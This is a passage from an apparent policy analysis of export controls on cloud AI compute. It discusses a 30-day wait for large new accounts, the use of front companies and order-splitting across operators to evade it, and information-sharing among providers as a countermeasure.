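The 30-day wait would also make a new name less useful to the developer. It would raise T for a large account from 1 day to 30. If officials still needed 14 days to find each new account and everyone checked, the share of time the developer was constrained would rise from 6.7% to 68%. Honest new customers would have to wait too, but large customers usually negotiate a contract first, and part of the wait would overlap with the negotiation. The reseller could defeat the rule by pretending that the developer was an old customer, and the threat of a listing is mainly meant to discourage this.

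A front company would remain the greatest weakness. It could wait 30 days, pass the identity check and present a believable business plan. The audit would show a large customer but not who was behind it. Investigators would need to trace the payments or find someone who knew about the arrangement, as they did in several of the smuggling cases. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need new contract terms that give them information about their customers' own customers. A front company could lie about its customers, but it would risk losing the cluster during a training run.

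The developer could also split its order among three operators, using a different front company for each. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that cloud providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud, because customers can split their work among several providers. Without this sharing, each operator would see a customer with about 667 H100s, which is below the threshold, so the 30-day wait would never begin.
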